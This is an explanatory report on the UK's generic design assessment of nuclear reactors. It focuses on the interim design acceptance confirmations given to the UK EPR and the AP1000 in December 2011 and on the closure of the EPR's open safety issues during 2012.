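# Interim design acceptance in the UK's generic design assessment of reactors

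## What is generic design assessment, and where does it sit in UK reactor licensing?

Generic design assessment (GDA) is a review that the UK's nuclear regulators carry out on a reactor design before, and separately from, any decision about where to build it. It began in 2007. The company that requests a review of its design, known as the requesting party, pays for the assessment. If the safety regulator is satisfied at the end, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, a statement that the design is suitable for construction on licensed sites in the UK. In December 2011 the regulator finished its planned work on the first two designs, the UK EPR and the Westinghouse AP1000. It gave each an interim version of that confirmation, with 31 safety issues still open on the EPR and 51 on the AP1000.

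### The regulators and the two phases

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses safety and security. The Environment Agency assesses radioactive waste, discharges and water use, and Natural Resources Wales now does the same in Wales. ONR and the Environment Agency judge a design separately, so a successful requesting party receives a confirmation from ONR and a Statement of Design Acceptability from the Environment Agency. A Joint Programme Office handles correspondence for both.

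GDA began before ONR existed. Until April 2011, ONR's inspectors belonged to the Nuclear Directorate of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general regulator of workplace safety, and the early GDA reports carry HSE's name. After a government-commissioned review recommended a dedicated nuclear regulator, HSE then set up ONR as an agency within itself. The Energy Act 2013 made ONR a separate statutory body.

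The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) started work on generic design assessment in 2005, as interest in new nuclear stations revived. It sent an outline to ministers in June 2006 for that year's Energy Review, and the government asked for a full version. HSE's *Public Report on the Generic Design Assessment of New Nuclear Reactor Designs*, published in March 2008, says the main reason was to give inspectors time to raise technical questions before any public planning inquiry into a particular site, and before anyone had committed money to construction, when the design could still be changed without rebuilding anything. There was also a commercial reason, because one generic safety case could support a fleet of identical stations and the regulator would not have to start afresh at each site.

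The process therefore has two phases. Phase 1 is GDA, which covers the design on an imagined "generic" site. Phase 2 covers the real site, the company that will run the station, and the licence and environmental permits it needs. The phases can overlap. HSE expected Phase 1 to take about three and a half years and Phase 2 about one, but Phase 1 took more than four years to reach even the interim stage. Kevin Allars, director for new nuclear build at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gave several reasons in the foreword to its *Summary of the detailed design assessment* (2011). ONR had too few staff at first and had to spread them over four designs, and the requesting parties struggled to understand what a UK regulator wanted from them. The Fukushima accident of March 2011 then delayed the conclusions by several months.

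### Four steps, on a sample

As it stood for these first designs, GDA had four steps, each going deeper than the last.

Step 1, in July and August 2007, was preparation. The two sides discussed requirements and signed the agreements that let the regulators recover their costs. In Step 2, which ran to March 2008, HSE looked for any fundamental flaw that would rule a design out, and for this it examined only the designers' top-level claims. Step 3 ran from June 2008 to November 2009 and went down to the level of whole systems, where inspectors tested the arguments behind the claims. Step 4 followed at once and took until December 2011. Here the inspectors turned to the detailed evidence, and at the end of it ONR had to decide whether to confirm the design. (The process has since changed and now has up to three steps.)

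The law does not require companies to go through GDA, but the government expects it for new stations. HSE's *Guidance on the Management of GDA Outcomes* (2010) states that a confirmation has no legal status and that the licensing regime does not require one. For a design that has entered GDA, however, HSE said it would want the full confirmation before it considered consent for safety-related construction of the "nuclear island", meaning the reactor building and the safety-related buildings around it.

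ONR's assessment of the AP1000 alone had cost about £23 million by the end of 2011, including around £7.5 million for outside contractors. Westinghouse supplied over 2,700 documents, ONR asked more than 1,500 formal technical questions, and the two held over 400 technical meetings during Step 4.

ONR assesses designs by sampling. Inspectors in each technical area choose what to examine according to how much risk depends on it, how novel it is, and similar criteria. Under the regulators' own minimum standard, an assessment was "meaningful" only if they had received enough information in every relevant technical area and had examined it thoroughly enough to reach a balanced judgement. The depth of sampling still varied. The Health and Safety Executive's *Public Report on the Generic Design Assessment of New Nuclear Reactor Designs* (2009), written at the end of Step 3, acknowledged that a shortage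 of staff had limited the sampling of the EPR in several areas, including fuel design and reactor chemistry, and HSE promised to catch up in Step 4. Design acceptance is therefore a judgement about a whole reactor based on a sample of the paperwork, and a list of open issues can include only problems that the designer disclosed or the inspectors found.

### Safety cases, ALARP and the Safety Assessment Principles

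The inspectors sample the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. HSE explained the three terms using the example of a family car. The brochure's figure of 55 miles per gallon in town is a claim, the lightweight materials and engine management system are arguments for believing it, and the results of independent tests are evidence.

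A reactor example works the same way. EDF and AREVA claimed that a fire or flood inside the EPR's buildings would not stop operators from shutting the reactor down and cooling it. They argued that the plant has four separate sets of safety equipment, any one of which can do the whole job, and that physical barriers keep a hazard in one from reaching the next. The evidence is in the plant layouts, which include the routes of individual cables. When HSE tested the argument in Step 3, it was generally satisfied, but it found places where the separation was incomplete. It also asked for better control of the doors in the barriers, which can't contain a fire if a door is propped open.

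The pre-construction safety report is the main document of the safety case in GDA. The requesting party freezes its design at an agreed date, the design reference point, so that it and the regulators are discussing the same reactor. For the AP1000 the date was 16 September 2010. Later changes go through formal control, and the regulators decide whether to include them in the assessment.

British law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021) sets out what this means in practice. The company usually shows, without an explicit calculation, that it has followed established good practice, which already reflects a view of what is reasonable. Where good practice is unclear or does not fully apply, the company must keep adding safety measures until the next one would take money, time or trouble grossly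 disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A measure is therefore still required if the money, time or trouble only slightly outweighs its benefit.

One of HSE's requests in Step 3 illustrates this test. Sizewell B, the UK's existing pressurised water reactor, has an emergency system that stops the chain reaction if the control rods fail to drop, by injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons. The EPR had no equivalent. HSE asked EDF and AREVA to justify the omission on ALARP grounds, rather than ordering them to add such a system.

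Inspectors judge such answers against the Safety Assessment Principles, a published set of expectations that HSE had revised in 2006 and compared with the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The principles include numerical targets for risk. The EPR's designers estimated early on that core damage would occur about once in a million years of operation, and HSE took this as a strong indication that the design would meet the targets. It added that such figures are estimates, not precise measurements.

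Generic design assessment and site licensing both belong to what regulators call a goal-setting regime. The regulator states the outcome, and the company decides how to reach it and has to prove that it has. In a prescriptive regime, by contrast, the regulator writes the technical rule, such as how many pumps a reactor needs and of what capacity, and checks that the company has obeyed it. Most conditions on a UK nuclear licence set goals, requiring the company to make and carry out "adequate arrangements" for some aspect of safety. This leaves room for unfamiliar designs, because nobody has to wait for a new rule, but it also means that a designer has no checklist to show when its work is finished. Two sets of engineers can disagree about whether the same document proves enough, and much of the work on the EPR and the AP1000 consisted of such disagreements.

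### The two designs, and the two that left

Both reactors are pressurised water reactors. Water under high pressure carries heat from the nuclear fuel to steam generators, where it boils water in a second circuit to make steam that drives a turbine. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. The two designs provide this cooling in nearly opposite ways.

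The UK EPR, from the French utility EDF and the French reactor builder AREVA, is a large plant of 1,600 to 1,660 megawatts, developed from the newest French and German reactors of the 1990s. It relies on plenty of powered equipment for safety. Its four sets of safety equipment, called trains, are in separate buildings, and each has its own water source, pumps, pipes and electrical supply. Computers run much of the control and protection, including the system that detects a fault and shuts the reactor down. In Step 3, HSE had serious doubts about the reliability of these computer systems and their independence from one another, and the dispute continued after interim acceptance.

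The AP1000, designed by the American company Westinghouse, is smaller, at about 1,100 megawatts. It derives from Westinghouse's earlier AP600, which the US regulator certified but nobody built. Its main safety systems are passive. In an accident, once a few valves have operated, they rely on gravity, natural circulation and compressed gas rather than pumps. For instance, water from a tank on the roof runs down over the steel containment vessel to carry heat away. Westinghouse claimed that operators would not need to act in the accidents the plant was designed for. The construction method was also new. Builders assemble large parts of the structure from modules, including panels with a concrete core between two layers of steel, which are used in the building that shields the reactor. ONR's questions about these panels led Westinghouse to change the design.

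Two other designs entered the assessment in July 2007, but Atomic Energy of Canada Limited withdrew its ACR-1000 in April 2008, and GE-Hitachi asked the regulators to suspend work on its ESBWR that September. Step 2 had found no shortfall that would rule out any of the four designs, so safety findings were not the obvious cause of these decisions.

### What has to follow before anyone can build

Neither an interim nor a full Design Acceptance Confirmation permits construction. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a company must hold a nuclear site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) before it installs or operates a reactor. ONR grants the licence to a named company for a defined site, after examining the organisation, the site and the safety case for the proposed plant. The company normally also needs ONR's consent under Licence Condition 19 before it starts safety-related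 construction, according to ONR's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment* (2017), published when the AP1000 received its full confirmation. ONR counts construction as starting with the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety, so some groundwork can come earlier. The company also needs environmental permits and planning permission. ONR can later set further hold points, such as the arrival of the first fuel, beyond which work cannot proceed without its agreement.

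According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012), the company planning two EPRs at Hinkley Point C, in Somerset, received its site licence on 26 November 2012. The reactor design received full confirmation 17 days later. Even with both, the company still needed a separate permission to build the reactors.

When ONR gives a full confirmation, it undertakes for ten years not to reopen matters settled in GDA, unless the design changes or new information emerges. By giving an interim confirmation, ONR told the industry that it expected to give a full one. A reactor still needed the remaining permissions before it could operate, and these could be withheld if an issue was unresolved.

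The main dates, most of them from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's own list of milestones, run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2007 | HSE and the Environment Agency publish the first GDA guidance |
| July 2007 | Four designs enter Step 1 |
| March 2008 | Step 2 ends; the ACR-1000 leaves in April and the ESBWR in September |
| November 2009 | Step 3 ends and Step 4 begins |
| June 2010 | The regulators publish guidance on how GDA can end, including interim acceptance |
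| March 2011 | The Fukushima accident delays conclusions due in June |
| April 2011 | HSE sets up ONR |
| July 2011 | The regulators publish the open issues for both designs |
| December 2011 | ONR gives both designs interim confirmation; Westinghouse pauses work on the AP1000 |
| December 2012 | ONR gives the EPR full confirmation |
| August 2014 | Westinghouse resumes work on the AP1000's issues |
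| March 2017 | ONR gives the AP1000 full confirmation |

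## On what terms were the two designs accepted in December 2011 with safety issues open?

ONR accepted the two designs under rules that HSE and the Environment Agency had published eighteen months earlier. It named each problem that the designers had to solve before construction, obtained a plan for solving it, and treated the rest of its assessment as finished. It told the designers that it did not intend to let anyone start building the nuclear island while any of these problems remained.

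### Three ways for an assessment to end

The earliest GDA guidance warned that some technical issues might remain at the end of Step 4. It contained little about how to handle them, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation later acknowledged in its summary report on the AP1000. HSE circulated a discussion paper in May 2009 and published the finished rules, the *Guidance on the Management of GDA Outcomes*, on 23 June 2010. It then expected to complete both assessments a year later.

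Under the Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) plan, regulators could be fully content with a design, largely content, or not content. If they were fully content, HSE would give full confirmation and GDA would end. If they were not content, because they saw a "significant, unacceptable shortfall" in the design or the submissions, HSE would give no confirmation. The company could then offer more work and might still earn an interim or full confirmation later.

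Regulators could give interim confirmation if they were largely content with a design. HSE would list the unresolved GDA Issues, and the requesting party had to have an agreed resolution plan for each one, setting out the work and how long it would take. HSE also had to be satisfied that the issues were resolvable and that the generic design had no "show-stoppers", either "present or anticipated". Ruling out anticipated show-stoppers is demanding, because an inspector has to judge whether the remaining work is likely to reveal a fatal problem as well as whether anyone has already found one. HSE set out no method for making that judgement.

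HSE used nearly the same words for the interim and full confirmations, saying in each case that it would be confident that a company could build and operate the design in the UK safely and securely. Only the description of the full confirmation added that this confidence was based on the submitted safety case. The phrase's omission from the interim description may be an accident of drafting, but it fits the situation, because while issues are open, the submitted case alone does not support the conclusion and the regulator must also rely on its expectations about future work.

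Even an interim confirmation ended the regulators' assessment of the submitted safety case, except for the listed issues. This protected the designer from another round of questions on the rest of the case. It also made it more serious to leave an issue off the list, because the regulators had committed not to reopen settled matters at the site stage.

Interim and full confirmations both lasted ten years, a period HSE modelled on the periodic safety reviews of existing nuclear sites. HSE set no separate deadline for resolving the issues and did not require the requesting party to resolve them. It described only what would happen "if" a requesting party decided to go on to the full confirmation. A design could therefore hold an interim confirmation for ten years with every issue still open.

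### Issue, finding or refusal

HSE defined a GDA Issue as an open matter that the regulators considered significant but resolvable, and that had to be resolved before they could consider construction of the nuclear island. An assessment finding was a matter they did not consider critical to that decision. Inspectors would record it in their reports, and the designer or future operator would deal with it during detailed design, procurement, construction or commissioning. ONR restated this definition in its AP1000 report and described findings as "important to safety", a phrase that is not in the 2010 text.

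HSE's example of a GDA Issue was the need for a safety case showing that buildings could withstand high winds and earthquakes, which it would require before permitting safety-related construction. As an example of a finding, it said inspectors might point out that the test programme for safety-critical machinery had to cover particular criteria. A failed pump could matter as much to safety as a weak wall, but the questions about buildings need answers earlier, because it is very hard to strengthen a foundation after pouring it, whereas nobody can test a pump before choosing a supplier.

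For each gap, the inspectors therefore had to decide whether the designer must settle it before construction began and, if so, whether they believed the designer could. If a gap had to be settled by then and they saw no prospect of that, it was a ground for refusal.

ONR refused neither design, but during the assessment it raised a Regulatory Issue on each, a separate label for a problem that might prevent acceptance if it stayed unresolved. The first, in April 2009, concerned the EPR's control and protection systems. The second, in February 2010, concerned the AP1000's steel-and-concrete modules, for which Westinghouse had neither an appropriate design code nor a design methodology. ONR closed the first in November 2010 and the second in June 2011, when the designers had dealt with most of the actions it had asked for. It moved the remaining work to the lists of GDA Issues, so a possible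 ground for refusal could become an open item before the designer had finished resolving it.

The EPR's human factors case shows how much an inspector might tolerate without refusing acceptance. Human factors is the study of what people can reliably do, and the case covered the safety actions that the designers expected of operators and maintenance staff. The Office for Nuclear Regulation concluded in its EPR summary that EDF and AREVA "have not presented an adequate safety case" for human factors. They had substantiated only a very small part of their key claims. They submitted much of the material late, and most of it came from documents for Flamanville 3, the EPR under construction in France.

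ONR nevertheless recorded all this as a single GDA Issue. It reasoned that the EPR had evolved from reactors with long operating experience, and that the plant's safety did not appear overly sensitive to human error. It also believed that designers could correct any deficiencies found later without undue effect on the civil structures. This last reason follows from HSE's sorting rule, because a fault that doesn't affect those structures is much less of an obstacle to acceptance.

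Whether a shortcoming became an issue or a finding depended just as much on judgement. Westinghouse's probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to harm, relied too heavily on old work for the AP600. ONR judged that it needed substantial improvement to meet modern standards. As it stood, the analysis could not support a reliable comparison with the numerical risk targets or an effective ALARP evaluation. Yet ONR raised only two GDA Issues on it, one requiring a modern analysis of fire risk and the other requiring proper calculations of how much equipment has to work for the plant to survive each accident. ONR recorded the remaining shortcomings as findings.

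ONR took reassurance from its own independent analysis, which suggested that the AP1000's risks were probably higher than Westinghouse had estimated, but lower than those of pressurised water reactors already in operation. Relying on this analysis seems a reasonable engineering judgement, but it means that on this topic the regulator supplied part of the argument that the designer's safety case should have made.

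ONR recorded 484 assessment findings on the EPR and 587 on the AP1000, or roughly 16 for every GDA Issue on the EPR and nearly 12 on the AP1000. It said it would have raised most of them at the site stage anyway, and that early notice gave future operators more time. The requesting party did not have to write resolution plans for the findings, but a future operator would need a programme for addressing them during design, construction and testing.

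ONR concluded that each design met the central legal test of reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable, but "subject to satisfactory resolution" of both the GDA Issues and the findings. For each reactor, that conclusion therefore depended on hundreds of matters that nobody could settle until a licensee had a site, suppliers and equipment to test.

Some gaps were not listed because ONR and the designers had agreed to leave them out of the assessment. These included quality assurance for equipment manufacture, varying the reactor's output to follow grid demand, and the use of mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium. A future licensee would have to address these matters if they arose, and ONR would look at them then.

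### What made a plan credible

Interim acceptance depended on the resolution plans, so ONR needed a standard for judging them. It called a plan credible if it gave persuasive arguments that the proposed work would be enough to address the issue in a timely manner. In deciding this, inspectors looked at:

- the scope of the work;
- the descriptions of the documents the company would deliver;
- the timetable and milestones;
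- the methods the company would use;
- the effect on the rest of the GDA submission.

A credible plan was evidence that an issue could be resolved, but it bound neither side. EDF and AREVA or Westinghouse could choose another, equally effective way of answering the issue, and ONR did not promise to agree with the answer or to finish assessing it by any particular date.

ONR also explained that "timely" referred to the duration of the plan, not its predicted start or end dates. A plan for a year's work could therefore be timely even if the work would not begin for five years. The criteria covered whether the work would be sufficient if someone did it, but not whether anyone would do it. This mattered a great deal to Westinghouse, which had suspended all work until a UK utility chose its design, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Allars told the magazine that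 EDF and AREVA had raised their budget for the process to £31 million, having spent £25 million so far, while Westinghouse's budget was frozen after it had spent £24 million.

### The letters of 14 December 2011

Allars signed two letters that day. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR™ Reactor* (2011) went to EDF and AREVA, and its *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the AP1000® Reactor* (2011) went to Westinghouse. The operative wording is the same in both. Each has one annex identifying the documents that describe the accepted design and another listing the open issues.

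In its letters, ONR first stated that issues "relating to the safety of the design" remained and that the companies had to resolve them before it could consider a full confirmation. On the basis of the resolution plans, it believed that all of the issues could be resolved, and it was "therefore content" to give an interim confirmation. It gave its view of the reactors themselves separately, in the summary reports of the same date. There it was "largely satisfied" with each design and thought that each "could be suitable" for construction on licensed UK sites.

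ONR's "current intent" was not to grant consent for safety-related construction of the nuclear island until it was satisfied on every listed issue and had given the full confirmation. It was firmer in the summary reports, where it wrote that no such construction "will be permitted" before then, and it announced publicly that neither reactor could be built in the UK until the issues were resolved.

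ONR did not explain the softer phrase in the letters, but the legal position may explain it. A confirmation had no legal status, so it could not prohibit anything. ONR could refuse consent only when a licensee asked for it, and in December 2011 no company held a licence for a new reactor of either design. ONR was telling the industry how it expected to decide a future request, and it could revise that intention without changing any law. The summary reports and the press announcement gave the public a firmer assurance than the letters gave the companies.

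The bar also applied to only one permission, the consent for the nuclear island. In the AP1000 summary, ONR said that it would not necessarily require a full confirmation before granting a site licence. The letters set no deadline for the companies to close the issues, only the ten-year validity period, which ran to December 2021.

The Environment Agency issued its own interim statements on the same day. It was content with the environmental aspects of the EPR design, apart from two issues it had raised jointly with ONR. One concerned the final consolidated set of documents, and the other the lessons of Fukushima.

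### The 82 issues

The annexes to the two letters divide the issues by technical topic as follows.

| Topic | UK EPR | AP1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal hazards (fire, flood, dropped loads and the like) | 4 | 6 |
| Civil engineering | 6 | 4 |
| Probabilistic safety analysis | 0 | 2 |
| Fault studies | 5 | 8 |
| Control and instrumentation | 6 | 10 |
| Electrical systems | 1 | 1 |
| Fuel design | 0 | 3 |
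| Reactor chemistry | 2 | 3 |
| Radiation protection | 1 | 1 |
| Mechanical engineering | 0 | 3 |
| Structural integrity | 2 | 6 |
| Human factors | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-cutting topics | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **31** | **51** |

Control and instrumentation (the systems that run the plant and shut it down when something goes wrong) has the most issues on the AP1000's list and ties with civil engineering for the most on the EPR's. Allars told Nuclear Engineering International that these issues were prominent for both vendors. ONR raised no issues on either design under security, radioactive waste, or the containment of severe accidents.

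The number of issues is a poor measure of how much was wrong, because some issues were much broader than others. The EPR's single human factors issue covers most of the safety case on that subject, while the AP1000's issue on the hydrogen dosing system concerns one late design change that ONR wanted more evidence would work. ONR's own summary groups the ten AP1000 issues on control and instrumentation into eight themes. The AP1000 had 20 more issues than the EPR, but this does not by itself show that it was less safe.

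The kind of gap each issue represents is a better guide. Many issues combine several kinds, but missing evidence and missing analysis account for most of both lists.

ONR had no significant concerns about the integrity of the EPR's electrical system, but EDF and AREVA had yet to supply the evidence for their claims about it. They also had to justify using ETC-C, their chosen design code for the civil structures, and show how reliable structures designed to it would be. Three of the six civil engineering issues related to that code. On the AP1000, ONR was not satisfied with the case for the squib valves in the passive core cooling system, which are fast-acting valves fired by an explosive charge. They were a new design that Westinghouse was still developing during the assessment. Prototype tests had gone fairly well, but ONR wanted a stronger justification for such important components.

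In several areas, ONR had not finished examining the evidence that existed. Important reports on how the EPR's most critical metal components would avoid fracture had arrived later than planned. Westinghouse changed the material of the AP1000's reactor coolant pump casing late in the process, and the technical reports on it were late too. Westinghouse also submitted part of its case on the release of radioactive material in an accident too late for ONR to complete its assessment of what it called an "important area". The regulator as well as the designers therefore had work to finish, which is slightly at odds with ONR's statement that it had reached the end of its planned assessment, although in each case the inspectors had seen enough to expect a satisfactory answer.

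Some issues were open because the designers had not yet analysed a situation, or had not analysed it in enough depth. EDF and AREVA needed to analyse the consequences of a crane dropping a heavy load. They also had more work to do on faults in which a pocket of water with too little boron, which absorbs neutrons, reaches the reactor core. Westinghouse had to show that the water tank inside the AP1000's containment could keep cooling the passive heat-removal system for 72 hours. It also had to finish showing that a pipe connected to the pressuriser, the vessel that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water, would survive 60 years of fatigue. Such analysis may confirm a design or show that it needs to change.

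In a smaller group of issues, ONR objected to the design itself or was waiting for design work that had not been done. The clearest example is the AP1000's spent fuel pool. Westinghouse relied partly on boron dissolved in the pool water to prevent a chain reaction among the stored fuel assemblies. ONR wanted the rack spacing and fixed neutron absorbers to be enough on their own, so that safety would not depend on the water's chemistry. It also wanted an independent way to detect leaks through the pool's structure.

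ONR also had more mundane objections to the AP1000. The design was in imperial units, and Westinghouse planned to convert the drawings for UK suppliers but keep imperial bolts and American steel sections. ONR thought this made mistakes on site more likely, because it relied on controls to catch errors instead of removing the chance of making them. Space for pipes and valves was so tight that Westinghouse proposed routinely freezing the contents of pipes to isolate them for maintenance, and ONR asked for further design work.

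ONR accepted the EPR design while an important safety system was largely still to be designed. EDF and AREVA had agreed to add a back-up protection system that did not use computers, but Allars told Nuclear Engineering International that the regulator was still waiting for many of the details of how it would work.

**Some documents were out of date.** Both lists include an issue requiring a consolidated final submission. This issue could hardly close before the others, because the submission had to include any changes they produced. For the EPR, the general specifications for the nuclear island's structures were examples from Flamanville 3 that needed amendment for the UK. The AP1000's records were more out of date. Its design reference listed up to 1,500 proposed changes, many of which Westinghouse had not fully incorporated into the design and safety documents. Westinghouse had also made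 some changes during Step 4 without formally notifying the regulators, so for a time inspectors were assessing documents that did not fully match the design.

The Fukushima accident happened after the designers had made their Step 4 submissions, and ONR responded by adding one issue to each list. ONR could not say in advance exactly what would satisfy this issue, as it could for the others. The designers had to take account of their own reviews and of the reports by the Chief Inspector of Nuclear Installations, the last of which was published in October 2011 and contained 38 recommendations. They also had to consider international work still under way, including European "stress tests" that experts would not review until early 2012. ONR published the plans for the other issues in July 2011 and the Fukushima plans in December. It was willing to accept a design while the contents of an issue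 were still growing, provided that the designer had a credible way of dealing with them.

### The AP1000's superseded safety report

A further weakness in the basis for acceptance was that the AP1000 safety case was out of date. In a footnote to the AP1000 letter, ONR identified the accepted case as the pre-construction safety report of December 2009, which Westinghouse had replaced in March 2011.

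ONR had found significant shortfalls in the content and technical quality of the 2009 report. Westinghouse filled many of the gaps in its answers to the inspectors' questions, then rewrote the report to bring those answers together. The new version arrived on 30 March 2011, too late for ONR to assess it within Step 4, so ONR relied on the old report and the separate answers. It deferred confirming that the new report captured them properly, and made this part of the AP1000's issue on consolidated documents. The EPR letter identifies a consolidated report of March 2011 and has no such footnote.

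The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the 2010 guidance, in which HSE had said that an interim confirmation, like a full one, would refer to a consolidated submission so that everyone would know what the regulators had accepted. For the AP1000, the accepted case was spread over a deficient report and a large body of correspondence. In effect, the consolidated submission had gone from being a requirement for interim acceptance to being one of the issues it left open. ONR acknowledged this in the footnote. The inspectors who had asked the questions presumably knew what the answers contained, but a utility or a member of the public would have found the case much harder to follow.

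### Did the timetable create the interim stage?

According to World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing*, a trade-press report published on the day of the announcement, the original deadline of mid-2011 was based mainly on national energy security objectives. By about the middle of the process, it was clear that the designers and regulators could not resolve every technical issue in time and would have to leave some for later. World Nuclear News reported this as background, not criticism, but the same facts support the objection that the regulators may have adopted an interim stage to meet a date set by the government's energy plans, rather than because a partly finished assessment was a sensible place to stop.

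The timing gives the objection some support, because HSE wrote detailed rules for leftover issues only when the assessments were well under way and the deadline was approaching. ONR could have kept Step 4 open until the designers had answered everything, and then given a full confirmation or none. Since an interim confirmation authorised no construction, much of its value was as a signal to investors. Horizon Nuclear Power, which had not yet chosen a reactor for its site in Wales, welcomed the process for giving it "confidence" that the designs were suitable and that approvals would come within a reliable time.

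ONR said it had "always envisaged" issues at the end of Step 4. In its experience, and that of regulators abroad, companies often need a long time to resolve technical questions because the answers require new analysis, redesign, tests or research. The early GDA guidance partly supports this account, since it had allowed for leftover issues. ONR also blamed late information and unclear safety arguments from the designers for some of the significant problems it met in Step 4, and it admitted that it had been short of staff. Because the end date was fixed, these delays were bound to leave more work unfinished.

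The date could also be moved, as the six-month delay after Fukushima showed. But ONR did not use the delay to shorten the lists, and the issues it published in July were the same ones it attached to the December letters. The regulators were willing to delay a decision to learn from a major accident, but not to let the designers finish their existing work. The timetable probably explains the timing of the decision and the length of the lists, but the available evidence does not show that ONR lowered the standard for closing an issue.

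The public had some opportunity to object. ONR counted 130 comments during Steps 2 to 4, of which 65 concerned the designs and 29 the GDA process, with the rest outside its scope. The Environment Agency also consulted on its preliminary view of the EPR between June and October 2010, and published responses to the points raised. That consultation closed nine months before the regulators published the lists of GDA Issues, so respondents could not comment on whether those issues were safe to leave open.

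ONR's main reply to concerns about accepting an unfinished case was that nobody could build either reactor until the issues were resolved. This is a strong answer to the fear that a reactor might operate with a known safety problem, but a weaker one to the concern that a company would commit to a design before the regulator had finished with it. World Nuclear News reported that AREVA had received an order for the heavy forgings for the first Hinkley Point reactor in July 2011, the month the issues became public. By mid-December EDF had a preferred bidder for £100 million of site preparation, and EDF and its partner Centrica had agreed with AREVA to start work on the main reactor systems in January. The inspectors' questions were supposed to come before such spending, which had begun at Hinkley Point with all 31 issues open.

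## How were the EPR's 31 issues closed in twelve months?

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) closed the EPR's issues one at a time between 28 March and 7 December 2012. EDF and AREVA sent the documents promised in each resolution plan. Inspectors assessed a sample and asked questions, and the companies revised their safety case or the reactor's design until the inspectors were satisfied. Most of the closures came in the last three months, when EDF was approaching its decision on whether to build at Hinkley Point.

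### Five confirmations, a panel and a letter

ONR normally sets out its reasoning in an assessment report, which then goes through review and publication. As the work progressed, it realised that this would delay each announcement by a few months. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment of the Electricité de France* (2012), it therefore adopted a quicker procedure. This began with written confirmation of five points:

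- EDF and AREVA had submitted all the information they had agreed to provide;
- ONR had reviewed it;
- EDF and AREVA had answered all the formal technical questions;
- they had identified all the relevant design changes;
- ONR judged the information an adequate response to the issue.

The first four points are mostly checks for completeness. Only the fifth is a judgement about safety, and ONR added a stage to its usual process to test it. The confirmation went to the Assessment Review Group, an internal panel for peer review and challenge, which made the final decision on closure. If the panel agreed, ONR wrote to EDF and AREVA and published the letter.

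The letters were short. The one on internal flooding, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Closure of GDA Issue* (2012), dated 2 November, repeats the five confirmations and gives no technical reasons. Those appeared in the full report in January 2013. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (2013) announced on 28 March, 15 weeks after it gave the design full confirmation, that it had published the reports on all 31 issues. It had released a long summary on the day of the confirmation, but some of the detailed reports were unfinished then, so outsiders could not check the reasoning on those issues before the decision.

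The close-out phase cost ONR about £7.5 million, including £1.1 million for 16 outside contracts. EDF and AREVA supplied around 450 documents and ONR asked 165 formal questions, or roughly 15 documents and five questions per issue. By the end of this phase, the whole EPR assessment had cost about £32 million, all charged to the designers, and nearly a quarter of that was spent after interim acceptance.

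The designers' customer, NNB GenCo, which was planning the Hinkley Point C station, also worked closely with EDF and AREVA on the responses. The Office for Nuclear Regulation credited NNB GenCo with helping to make the responses complete, but said the company's main interest was in "positive and early outcomes" that would let it get on with detailed design and contracts.

### The flooding issue, step by step

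The internal flooding issue, GI-UKEPR-IH-03, shows how much could change between a resolution plan and a closure letter. Internal flooding is flooding from the plant's own pipes and tanks. A flood in one of the EPR's four safety trains is tolerable as long as the water cannot reach another train.

In Step 4, inspectors had found that the flooding claims in the pre-construction safety report did not match the designers' analysis of possible water sources. In the text of the issue, *Internal Flooding Safety Case*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asked for a deterministic analysis, which assumes a failure happens and works out whether the plant can cope. The designers had to start with an unchecked flood and only then take account of barriers, drains, shut-off systems and operators.

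The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Close-out for the EDF and AREVA UK EPR™ Reactor* (2013) describes how EDF and AREVA divided the work into two parts. First, they calculated the most water each system could release into each safety building if nobody closed a valve by hand, and compared it with the volume the bottom of the building could hold. They treated the supply as unlimited if a tank refilled automatically. Second, where the water would not fit, they considered stronger barriers, automatic shut-off or action by operators.

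ONR was content with this approach except for one assumption. The designers assumed that pipes wider than 50 mm would leak rather than break if they were "moderate-energy" pipes, which run at lower pressures and temperatures. They calculated the area of the hole as the pipe's diameter times its wall thickness, divided by four. For a pipe 200 mm across with walls 8 mm thick, that gives 400 square millimetres, about one-eightieth of the pipe's cross-section, so a complete break would release water far faster.

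Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency allows the designers' assumption. The 50 mm threshold was German practice, and a workshop of French and German regulators had recommended it for the EPR. EDF also reported that such pipes in its own plants had only ever leaked, except after major direct impacts, even though many of its fire-fighting pipes were prone to corrosion.

ONR's inspectors acknowledged the international guidance but said it did not meet their own expectations. Designers could rule out a complete break only for a "high integrity component", which needed a special case showing that it would not fail. For every other pipe, they had to work out the consequences of gross failure. They could use realistic assumptions, ONR wrote, but "that does not extend to classing a small leak as a gross failure".

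ONR made a second objection in the same letter, after reviewing a revised analysis received on 26 January. It told the designers that their flood provisions were "not ALARP", because the provisions relied too much on people closing valves in time and the designers had dismissed the engineered alternatives without enough analysis. ONR also would not let them leave the matter entirely to the site stage, since the problem concerned the generic design.

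EDF and AREVA then produced a third report, which assumed complete breaks. In most cases operators would still have hours to respond, but three systems needed changes.

| System | Where the flood occurs | Time before it threatens more than one train | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-fighting water | Annulus (the gap between the two containment walls) | 39 minutes | Seven manual valves motorised, four motorised valves added, automatic shut-off |
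| Essential service water (seawater for cooling) | Safeguard buildings, which house the four trains | 36 minutes | Extra flood sensors, so that operators can stop the pump and switch to another train |
| Demineralised water | Annulus | 69 minutes | One manual valve motorised, and a new procedure for shutting off the system |

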